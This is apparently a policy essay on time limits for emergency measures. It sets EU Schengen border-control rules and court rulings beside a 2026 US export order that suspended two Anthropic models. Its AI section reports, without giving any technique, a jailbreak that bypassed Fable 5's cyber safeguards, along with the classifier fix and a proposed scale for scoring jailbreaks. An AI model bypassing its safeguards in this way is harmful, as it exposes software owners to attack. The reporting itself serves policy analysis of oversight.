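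Governments changed their stated reasons for border checks more than they changed the checks. Denmark cited asylum seekers in 2016, organised crime from Sweden in 2019, the war in Ukraine in 2022 and Russian sabotage in 2025, while its checks remained focused mainly on the German border. France cited the Euro 2016 football tournament, the Rugby World Cup, the Olympics and a G7 summit, along with a terrorist threat it described as persistent.

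The Code's reporting duty did not help either, because it began only when a government lifted its controls, and these five had not lifted theirs. After six years, none had submitted a report, and the auditors found that the Commission had done nothing to obtain the information.

### Why the Commission did not sue

The Commission can use an infringement procedure to take a government to the EU Court of Justice for breaking EU law. If the government ignores the judgment, the Commission has to bring a second case to obtain a fine.

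Suing over most COVID-19 controls would have been pointless, because a case is inadmissible if the breach has ended by the deadline in the Commission's final warning. The older controls had lasted six years by the time of the audit, so this rule does not explain why the Commission never sued over them, even though it considered them neither necessary nor proportionate. It chose dialogue instead, and the auditors saw no results from it.

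According to Salomon, the Commission was reluctant to sue governments because it wanted their support for a reform of the Code, which it proposed in 2017 and again in 2021. Commission officials drafted several formal opinions on the controls, but the commissioners' political staff stopped their publication. One official described such an opinion as "a shot across the bow", because a lawsuit would be the logical next step.

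This account rests partly on five anonymous interviews, and Salomon had a stake in the dispute. But the auditors' findings are consistent with it. By 2022, the Commission had published only one opinion on the long-running controls, in October 2015, and that one supported Austria and Germany.

### The NW ruling of 2022

In August 2019, Austrian police stopped Salomon at the Slovenian border as he drove home from holiday. He refused to show his passport, arguing that the controls were illegal, and was fined €36. He appealed, and an Austrian court asked the EU Court of Justice how to interpret the time limit. The case is known as *NW*, the initials the Court gave him.

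The Court ruled on 26 April 2022. Its reasoning had five steps:

1. The absence of controls is the rule in the Schengen Area, so courts must read the exceptions narrowly.
2. Six months is a firm maximum. In a passage quoted by Courthouse News, the Court explained that EU lawmakers had considered this long enough for a country to find other ways of meeting the threat, if necessary with other countries' help.
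3. The six months can start again only if the country faces a new serious threat. As eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Reintroduction of Internal Border Checks* summarises the ruling, this threat must be distinct from the original one. Fresh evidence about the old threat is not enough.
4. The EU treaties leave internal security to national governments, but a government cannot use this to exceed the limit. The Code is part of a "comprehensive framework", in words quoted by the EU Migration Law Blog, that already takes national security into account.
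5. Austria did not appear to have shown any new threat since November 2017, when the last Council recommendation expired. The Austrian court had to make the final finding, and it agreed five weeks later.

The third step explains how both kinds of control could exist at one border. A pandemic differs in kind from irregular migration, so Germany could start a new six-month period for COVID-19 in March 2020, but this gave it no extra time for its migration controls.

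### What governments and national courts did next

Austria cancelled Salomon's fine, paid most of his legal costs and kept the controls. On 11 May 2022, it extended them for another six months. When members of parliament asked how this complied with the ruling, the government replied that it had evaluated the situation and found a new threat, though the threat was still migration. Denmark's justice minister told parliament that the threat was new enough, but could not deny that the Court might disagree. Sweden, Germany and France also kept their controls.

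France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld the French controls. It counted a threat as "new" if circumstances had changed its timing, scale or origin, and cited events such as an attack on a prison in Syria. Under that definition, almost any government could find a new threat every six months.

German courts had a different difficulty, because a border check ends within minutes and leaves nothing to annul by the time a judge hears the case. A traveller can ask the court to declare the check unlawful, but normally has to show either a serious violation of rights or a likelihood of another unlawful check. Munich's administrative court dismissed a traveller's claim because crossing the border several times a year was not enough, though it remarked that the controls very probably broke EU law.

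Bavaria's higher administrative court later took the opposite view. It accepted a claim from an academic who often crossed the border and treated the Code's time limits as absolute. It also considered only the reasons Germany had given in its official notice, an approach that prevents a government from offering a better justification after it is sued.

Another reason Austria's controls were hard to stop is that they depended on a ministerial regulation that the government replaced every six months, and cases in Austria's administrative courts often take at least that long. A court could therefore strike down one regulation when the next was already in force.

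### Nordic Info and pandemic travel bans

The Court of Justice did not rule on pandemic travel bans until 5 December 2023, 22 months after Finland ended its COVID-19 controls. In 2020, Belgium had banned non-essential travel to and from countries it classed as "red zones", and required arrivals from them to take a test and quarantine. It briefly classed Sweden as a red zone in July. Nordic Info, a travel agency specialising in Scandinavia, cancelled its trips between Belgium and Sweden and sued the Belgian state for compensation.

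The Court held that EU law allows such rules in a pandemic. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, governments must give reasons for the rules, which must be clear, precise, non-discriminatory, proportionate and open to challenge. The judgment also confirmed the Commission's view from March 2020 that a pandemic can be a serious enough threat to justify border controls. But a government that uses these controls must follow the Code, including its time limits.

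In *EU Court of Justice on Travel Bans and Border Controls*, Dąbrowska-Kłosińska criticises the ruling as deferential to national governments. The ruling does give them wide discretion over what to ban. It came too late to make any government lift a measure, but a claim for compensation, unlike an infringement case, can go ahead after a measure has ended.

### The 2024 reform

Governments and the European Commission responded to the conflict by changing the law, and the reformed Schengen Borders Code has applied since July 2024. The table compares the old and new rules, based on Salomon's article and the Commission's summary of the current law.

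| | Old Code | Reformed Code |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen threat | Up to 10 days at first, two months in total | Up to one month at first, three months in total |
| Foreseeable threat | Six months in total | Up to six months at a time, two years in total; three years in a "major exceptional situation" |
| Large-scale migration | Not a ground in itself | Can be a ground |
| Government's report | After lifting | After lifting, and whenever controls have lasted another 12 months |
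| Large-scale health emergency | No separate procedure | The Council can authorise controls for up to six months at a time, with no overall maximum |

The new Code also requires governments to consider alternatives more carefully. Before restoring controls, a government must assess whether other measures would achieve the same aim, such as police checks away from the border or closer cooperation with the neighbouring police. After six months, every extension notice must include a risk assessment that shows in more detail why controls are still a temporary last resort. The Commission must give its own assessment once controls have lasted more than 12 months.

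The health procedure is the larger change in principle. The Council can act only on a proposal from the Commission, and each authorisation lapses unless both renew it, so no government can extend it alone. The procedure would probably be too slow for the first days of a pandemic, but governments could presumably start with the one-month rule for unforeseen threats and switch to it afterwards.

Salomon argues that the reform legalised what governments had been doing unlawfully. The reform's defenders could answer that a longer limit is better than a short one that governments ignore, provided that they comply with the longer one.

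The two-year limit was first tested in autumn 2026. If the two years are counted from each country's first notice after the reform, which is generous to the governments, the limit was reached on 15 September for Germany's controls with five of its neighbours, on 31 October for France and on 11 November for Denmark. All three extended their controls. To do so lawfully, they would need either a major exceptional situation or, if the reasoning in *NW* still applies, a new threat.

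### Controls in force in December 2026

Eight Schengen countries were still checking travellers at internal borders in early November, and seven had announced they would continue into 2027, according to 24 Канал's *В цих 7 країнах Шенгенської зони досі проводять перевірки на кордоні* (2026). The eighth is presumably Italy, whose latest notice on the Commission's list runs to 18 December. The grounds for the checks in the table come from the same list, as of August.

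| Country | Borders | Main grounds | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovakia, Slovenia | Irregular migration, strain on the asylum system | 2027 |
| Denmark | Germany | Russian sabotage, terrorism, organised crime | About 11 May 2027 |
| France | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain, Switzerland | Terrorism, people smuggling | 30 April 2027 |
| Germany | All nine land neighbours | Irregular migration, strain on the asylum system | At least mid-March 2027 |
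| Italy | Slovenia | Terrorists among migrants, people smuggling | 18 December 2026, unless extended |
| Norway | Ports with ferries from the Schengen Area | Russian sabotage, threats to the energy sector | 2027 |
| Poland | Germany, Lithuania | Irregular migration | 2027 |
| Sweden | All internal borders | Organised crime, violent Islamism | 2027 |

The German date comes from Tageblatt's *Dobrindt will Grenzkontrollen bis mindestens Mitte März* (2026) and the French one from Brémont's *Contrôles aux frontières Schengen prolongés en France* (2026). B.T.'s *Midlertidig grænsekontrol mod Tyskland forlænges med et halvt år* (2026) reported that Denmark announced a six-month extension on 14 October, partly because of events in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. Italy had already cited large-scale irregular entries into Ceuta when it began checking flights and ships from Spain on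 1 August. A week later, Spain began checking arrivals from Italy.

On 2 June 2026, the Commission finally published opinions on long-running controls in nine countries. It recommended phasing them out gradually and making more use of alternatives and regional cooperation (Wahl, 2026, *Commission: Internal Border Controls by Nine Member States Should Phase Out*). Slovenia's controls ended nine days later. The Netherlands had announced controls until 30 September and no longer had them in November. Both countries may have had other reasons for ending controls, since new EU asylum rules also took effect in June. The other seven countries kept their controls.

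German courts have been more direct. On 2 July, Munich's administrative court ruled that checks on three men at the Austrian border had been unlawful, but the men must still accept further checks, ntv's *Gericht gibt Klägern gegen rechtswidrige Grenzkontrollen recht* (2026) reported. Schulze's *Kontrollen an deutschen Landesgrenzen* (2026) reported that by September every German ruling on the current controls had found them unlawful, as the interior ministry had to concede. In November, Dresden's administrative court found that checks at the Polish and Czech borders also broke EU law, according to Schebitz's *Grenzkontrollen Polen Tschechien* (2026). The ministry is still continuing them, according to MiGAZIN's *Zwei Urteile aus Dresden* (2026), an opinion piece on what this does to the credibility of the rule of law.

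### The governments' case

Governments argue that if terrorists or smugglers are as active in the seventh month as in the first, lifting controls leaves the public less safe. Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, found this persuasive. According to the Court's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Cases C-368/20 and C-369/20* (2021), he thought a country facing a persistent serious threat could keep controls for more than six months, under particularly strict conditions.

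A single government also cannot fix every cause of the problem. Germany does not guard Greece's coast or run Italy's asylum system, but German voters will still blame their own interior minister if reception centres overflow. EUAA's *EU Commission issues opinions on prolonged reintroduction of internal border controls* reports that the Commission accepted in its June opinions that governments had legitimate concerns about security and migration.

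These are good arguments for a longer limit, which governments obtained in 2024, but weaker arguments for exceeding it. The controls also burden border regions. taz's *Verlängerung der Grenzkontrollen* (2026) reported that a German chamber of commerce in one such region was disappointed by the latest extension. After 11 years, a government should be able to show what its controls achieve that police checks inside the country would not.

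### What makes a time limit bind

Time limits work most easily when the threat passes. Slovakia restored controls in April 2025 because of foot-and-mouth disease in Hungary and lifted them on 21 May, almost seven weeks before its notice ran out. "High levels of irregular migration" has no such natural end. A government that uses this ground could state in its first notice the number of irregular entries below which it would lift the controls, so that any change to the test in later extensions would be visible.

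The decision to start a new period also needs to belong to someone other than the authority that wants it. Under the ordinary procedure, the government that wants the controls decides whether it faces a new threat, and everyone else has to object afterwards. Under the health procedure, controls end unless the Commission and the Council agree to continue them. The FRONTIER Act, the US House bill on dangerous AI models, is closer to the ordinary procedure, because the Secretary of Commerce alone would decide on each renewal.

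Someone must be able to enforce the limit before the next renewal. The Commission enforced it poorly while it needed the same governments' support for its reform, and travellers who went to court could usually win only a declaration about a check that was already over. A court that could suspend the controls within weeks would be able to enforce the limit in time. Compensation for delayed commuters and hauliers, which Salomon suggests seeking, would also discourage overruns, because a government would have to pay for every month it went over the limit.

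## An AI suspension in practice: the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026, a US government order barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for everyone. The order had no expiry date, but the government withdrew it after 18 days. The government had sent it as a private letter, and its wording became public only because journalists obtained copies.

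### Nine hours on 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for defensive work.

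Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

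The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company got. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

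Anthropic let that deadline pass. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which took effect immediately. By about 10 pm, both models were offline. (Some later accounts describe the 90 minutes as the time allowed for obeying the letter, but that deadline came first.)

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time. Australia's entry ban had also relied on private companies to sort people by nationality, but airlines could check passports.

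### Export controls and "deemed exports"

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS can send one without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The department had never used one this broadly.

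The order was formally a licence requirement, so Anthropic could have applied for permission to serve foreign users. It covered both models, every country and every "foreign person" anywhere. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, quotes a threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying the order.

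The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents. An Anthropic engineer with permanent residence could therefore keep working on the models, while a colleague on a temporary visa could not.

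Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
2. A BIS regulation lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

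Neither ground clearly makes using a model an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 never receives a copy of the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to regulate it.

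One possible answer for the government is that access to a model may give away some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument is enough. BIS does not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

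Rozenshtein (2026) offers another theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*: some of a model's replies, such as working code for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. But the letter named whole models, not particular kinds of reply.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible three days after the order, before its text was public. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". A control on the parameters themselves would have been the easiest part to defend, but it would have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers and almost none of its customers.

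### What the letter left unexplained

Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. According to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. The reports are compatible if he named the type of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts showing that it existed.

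He also did not explain which military uses the models made possible. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian nurse and a Russian intelligence officer.

The letter also set no condition that Anthropic could meet to end the licence requirement. It applied "until further notice", and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it would end only when BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

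Officials gave conflicting accounts of what would end the suspension. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. By the following week, Herrera and Nolan reported, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Anthropic could fix the jailbreak but had little control over the government's security work. If safeguards that nobody could bypass had been the actual requirement, Fable 5 might never have returned.

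### The government's account

Sacks published the fullest version of the government's case the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last step and denied that it was related to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

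In those disputes, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was challenging the label in court. Rozenshtein notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. That weakens Sacks's denial, although Hegseth did not issue the order.

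The jailbreak may not have been the only security concern. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to its Mythos access list after the government approved 111. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

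In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order was based on an assessment of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Anthropic's account

Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion, and it had just filed confidentially to go public. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the flaws the model had found were minor and already known, and that other companies' models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set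 out in law.

The company also stressed that the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, while a source close to the company told Axios only that the government had not objected. The second is the more limited claim and probably safer to rely on.

After the order ended, Anthropic published the results of its own tests, in which several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable 5 and every model tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion to the report's findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

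If weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. But the government worried that a bypass might unlock other capabilities in the underlying model, and tests that repeat one set of findings cannot rule that out. Amazon declined to discuss what its researchers had found.

### How the order ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington within two days of the shutdown, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. The first breakthrough was a letter from Lutnick dated 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick cited "significant progress" and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

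On 30 June he withdrew the order entirely.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | Selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved US organisations; Anthropic seeking approval for more partners, including some abroad |

The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, because the government trusted the organisations using it.

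For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before. CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the original safeguards, the need to take the models offline within hours is harder to explain.

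Lutnick's formal reason for the withdrawal, which he posted on X and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes, was that BIS had evaluated the risks of diversion that the models "now presented". His letter also listed what Anthropic had agreed to do, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
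- work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic's own announcement went further, promising designated government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for government testing.

Much of this has no direct connection to the jailbreak. The government ended an emergency order over one flaw partly in return for promises about models that did not yet exist. Those promises may well be sensible, but an official who can get them this way has a reason to prolong a suspension after the original problem is fixed. In September, Lutnick told Axios that the administration now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

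After withdrawing the licence requirement, the department could still reimpose it if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane objected in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the detailed terms of those commitments were secret and that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the controls. The firm had represented a customer that sued over the order, but its objection is fair.

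### Customers, foreign staff and allied governments

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been available for only three days, and the company's other models kept working. Few customers can have come to depend on it by then. The disruption is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government suspended a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year.

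The suspension caused trouble for some customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that their software might call one of the suspended models indirectly, for instance if it switched automatically to the latest version. Companies also had to check whether foreign employees could still reach either model through another supplier. Contracts offered little help because, as Spencer Fane pointed out, 18 days is longer than the brief outages for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than the kind of failure that might let a customer cancel.

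Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. The company claimed that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the judge never ruled on whether access to a model is an export.

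The order also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks. Rozenshtein had warned that a control on the models could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

The order did not exempt allied governments. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the EU then had to negotiate with the White House instead of Anthropic. Britain also lobbied for an exemption (Chandler, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, 2026), but the list of 26 June contained only American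 organisations.

Some European politicians called this a "kill switch" and demanded that Europe build its own models. Christakis (*The Anthropic episode*, 2026) rejects that reading, arguing that the order may have reflected a genuine security concern and was not aimed at Europe. The order's wording supports him, since it treated all foreigners alike. But European security teams that used the models still lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

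### Notice, reasons and appeal

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

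The members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. A company asking for an exception could therefore face more scrutiny than the department did when it imposed the restriction.

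There was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A shared scale would make it easier to state in advance when a government will act. But Anthropic is drafting this one with other technology companies, and the first criterion closely matches Anthropic's own defence in June.

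The order has influenced companies that never received such an order. A presidential order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release and had said that it did not create mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government lacks a standard way to evaluate such risks and needs remedies short of a shutdown.

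### Earlier blocks of AI services

Other governments had already suspended AI services, but only within their own borders. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data leak at OpenAI, it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. On 11 April, the Garante listed its requirements, which included clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. OpenAI met enough of them to reopen the service on 28 April.

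Many Italians did not wait for the block to be lifted. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose.

In January 2025, the Garante questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek about its chatbot and ordered a block two days later. DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator instead persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its app from 15 February while the company brought its privacy practices into line with Korean law. People who already had the app could keep using it.

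Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026, after users used it to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Both countries restored access after xAI promised stronger safeguards. Indonesia warned that it would block Grok again if the violations resumed.

| Block | Time to impose | Time until lifted | Condition for lifting | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
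| Italy, ChatGPT | 10 days after the data leak | 29 days | Published list of privacy and age-check requirements | Virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location |
| Italy, DeepSeek | 2 days after first questions | Apparently still in force | Compliance with EU data protection law | VPNs; downloaded copies of the model |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | 15 days after first questions | 72 days | Changes to privacy practices | Website; apps already installed |
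| Indonesia, Grok | About two weeks after the images spread | 22 days | Stronger safeguards, with monitoring | VPNs |
| Malaysia, Grok | About two weeks after the images spread | 12 days | Stronger safeguards | VPNs |
| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 1 day after Amazon's warning | 18 days | None published; new safeguard and commitments | None for customers, because the models were off everywhere |

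Five of the six blocks ended within about ten weeks, each after the company made changes or promised to. Italy's block on DeepSeek seems to have lasted because the company denied that the regulator had any authority over it. Italy's published list of conditions let OpenAI's users see what the company still had to do, though it did not make Italy faster than the United States at lifting its block.

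## Testing whether the border precedents transfer to AI

Australia's exit ban and the US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both took effect within about a day, but the ban lasted 754 days and the order lasted 18. The table compares them with the other main measures. The time to impose is counted from the decision until the measure had legal force for border measures, and from the event or inquiry that prompted the measure for AI measures. "Nobody" in the last column means the measure would lapse unless officials renewed it.

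| Measure | Time to impose | Duration | Expiry date | Exit criterion | Who had to act to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, general entry ban | 1 day | 838 days (703 for vaccinated visa holders) | None | Vaccination rate for some groups, from August 2021 | Federal government |
| Australia, exit ban | Under 1 day | 754 days (586 for vaccinated people) | Only that of the emergency, extended eight times | 80% vaccinated, from August 2021 | Nobody, unless the government wanted to lift it early |
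| Australia, cruise ship ban | 1 day | 763 days | Its own at first, then that of the emergency | None | Nobody |
| Australia, arrival caps | 3 days | 476 days for vaccinated Australians in some states | Dates that leaders repeatedly extended | 80% vaccinated, from August 2021 | Federal and state leaders |
| Australia, India travel pause | 3 days | 12 days | Yes | None | Nobody |
| Australia, Omicron travel pause | About 1 day | 17 days | Yes, extended once | None | Nobody |
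| Germany, COVID-19 controls at the Austrian border | At once | 3 months | In every notice | None | Nobody |
| Germany, migration controls at the Austrian border | At once | Over 11 years so far | In every notice | None | Nobody |
| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 1 day | 18 days | None | None published | Commerce secretary |
| Italy, ChatGPT | 10 days | 29 days | None announced | Published list, 12 days into the block | Data protection authority |
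| Italy, DeepSeek | 2 days | Apparently still in force | None announced | Compliance with EU data protection law | Data protection authority |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | 15 days | 72 days | None announced | Changes to privacy practices | DeepSeek and the privacy regulator |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok | About 2 weeks | 22 and 12 days | None announced | Stronger safeguards | Each government |

The time to impose varies little across the cases because of how they were selected. An order that took six months to prepare would not count as an emergency suspension, and a government that considered an order but decided against it would not be on the list. The cases show that governments can act within days, but not how often they do so when they should.

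Durations range from 12 days to more than 11 years, so emergency suspensions do not always end slowly. Expiry dates do not account for the difference, since the short India travel pause and Germany's long-running migration controls both had one. The renewal requirements seem to matter more, as the India pause needed a new order to continue, while Germany's controls needed only another notice.

The 13 rows also amount to far fewer than 13 independent tests, because the six Australian measures came from one government facing one virus, and four of them depended on the same emergency declaration. The dangers differed too, and regulators may have lifted the blocks on chatbots quickly because mishandled personal data is less frightening than a pandemic.

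The Option Space, a Substack publication, had a similar problem when it examined whether disasters lead to international agreements. It chose well-documented cases that people often cite in debates about AI, but made sure their outcomes differed. For example, Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within five months, while the Three Mile Island reactor accident led to no treaty. The border and AI cases similarly differ in how long they lasted, so they can suggest what makes a suspension long, but they are much less useful for explaining what makes one fast.

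### The argument for transfer

The argument that AI suspensions will follow the pattern of Australia's exit ban goes as follows:

1. In an emergency, officials can act on thin evidence.
2. Ending a measure exposes them to blame if harm follows, while keeping it costs them little.
3. Both of these things are also true of AI.
4. AI suspensions will therefore come fast and end slowly.

The cases support the claim about thin evidence well. Chatham House compared the pandemic with the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, and found that authority tends to concentrate in a crisis, which lets some officials bypass those who could normally block them. The Australian National Audit Office, for example, found that the chief medical officer often took proposals straight from his expert committee to meetings of government leaders, leaving other departments little time to advise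 on economic and social effects. Similarly, no other department reviewed the US order of June 2026, which Rozenshtein called a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts".

However, Chatham House also found that responses stall when people dispute who has authority. Such disputes are likely with AI because the developer usually knows more about its model than the government does and can publish its own tests. Officials can act on thin evidence if the law lets one of them act alone, as export controls did in June and the FRONTIER Act would. Under Anthropic's draft bill, they would have to persuade a judge first.

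The claim about blame is only partly right, because keeping a restriction carries little political risk when the people it hurts are few, scattered or foreign. Australian ministers could keep the exit ban because it hurt small groups while most voters approved. But most Schengen governments dropped their COVID-19 controls before the summer holidays of 2020, when keeping them would have annoyed millions of voters and damaged the tourist trade.

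Officials could fear blame more for restoring an AI model than they did for reopening borders. An infection can rarely be traced to one minister's decision to admit travellers, but a company's records might show that an attacker used a model the week after it was restored. It would also be clear which official had allowed it back. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that a single letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ended the June order.

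Lutnick could reduce that risk because an official who obtains concessions can present the end of a suspension as a success. According to Bove (2026), he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests. Australia's health minister had no one to negotiate with because the threat was a virus.

Keeping the US order in force also brought political and legal pressure. Within two weeks, members of Congress from both parties had demanded an explanation, a customer had sued, and allied governments were asking for access. The cases therefore support only the narrower conclusion that an AI suspension is likely to outlast its reasons if the people it hurts have little influence over the official who can end it, and if that official never has to defend keeping it.

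### Switching off, copying and replacing a model

A government needs thousands of people to close a border. Germany had to post police at its crossings, and Australia's Department of Home Affairs moved many visa staff to work on travel exemptions. To suspend a model that runs on central servers, a government needs only the developer to comply.

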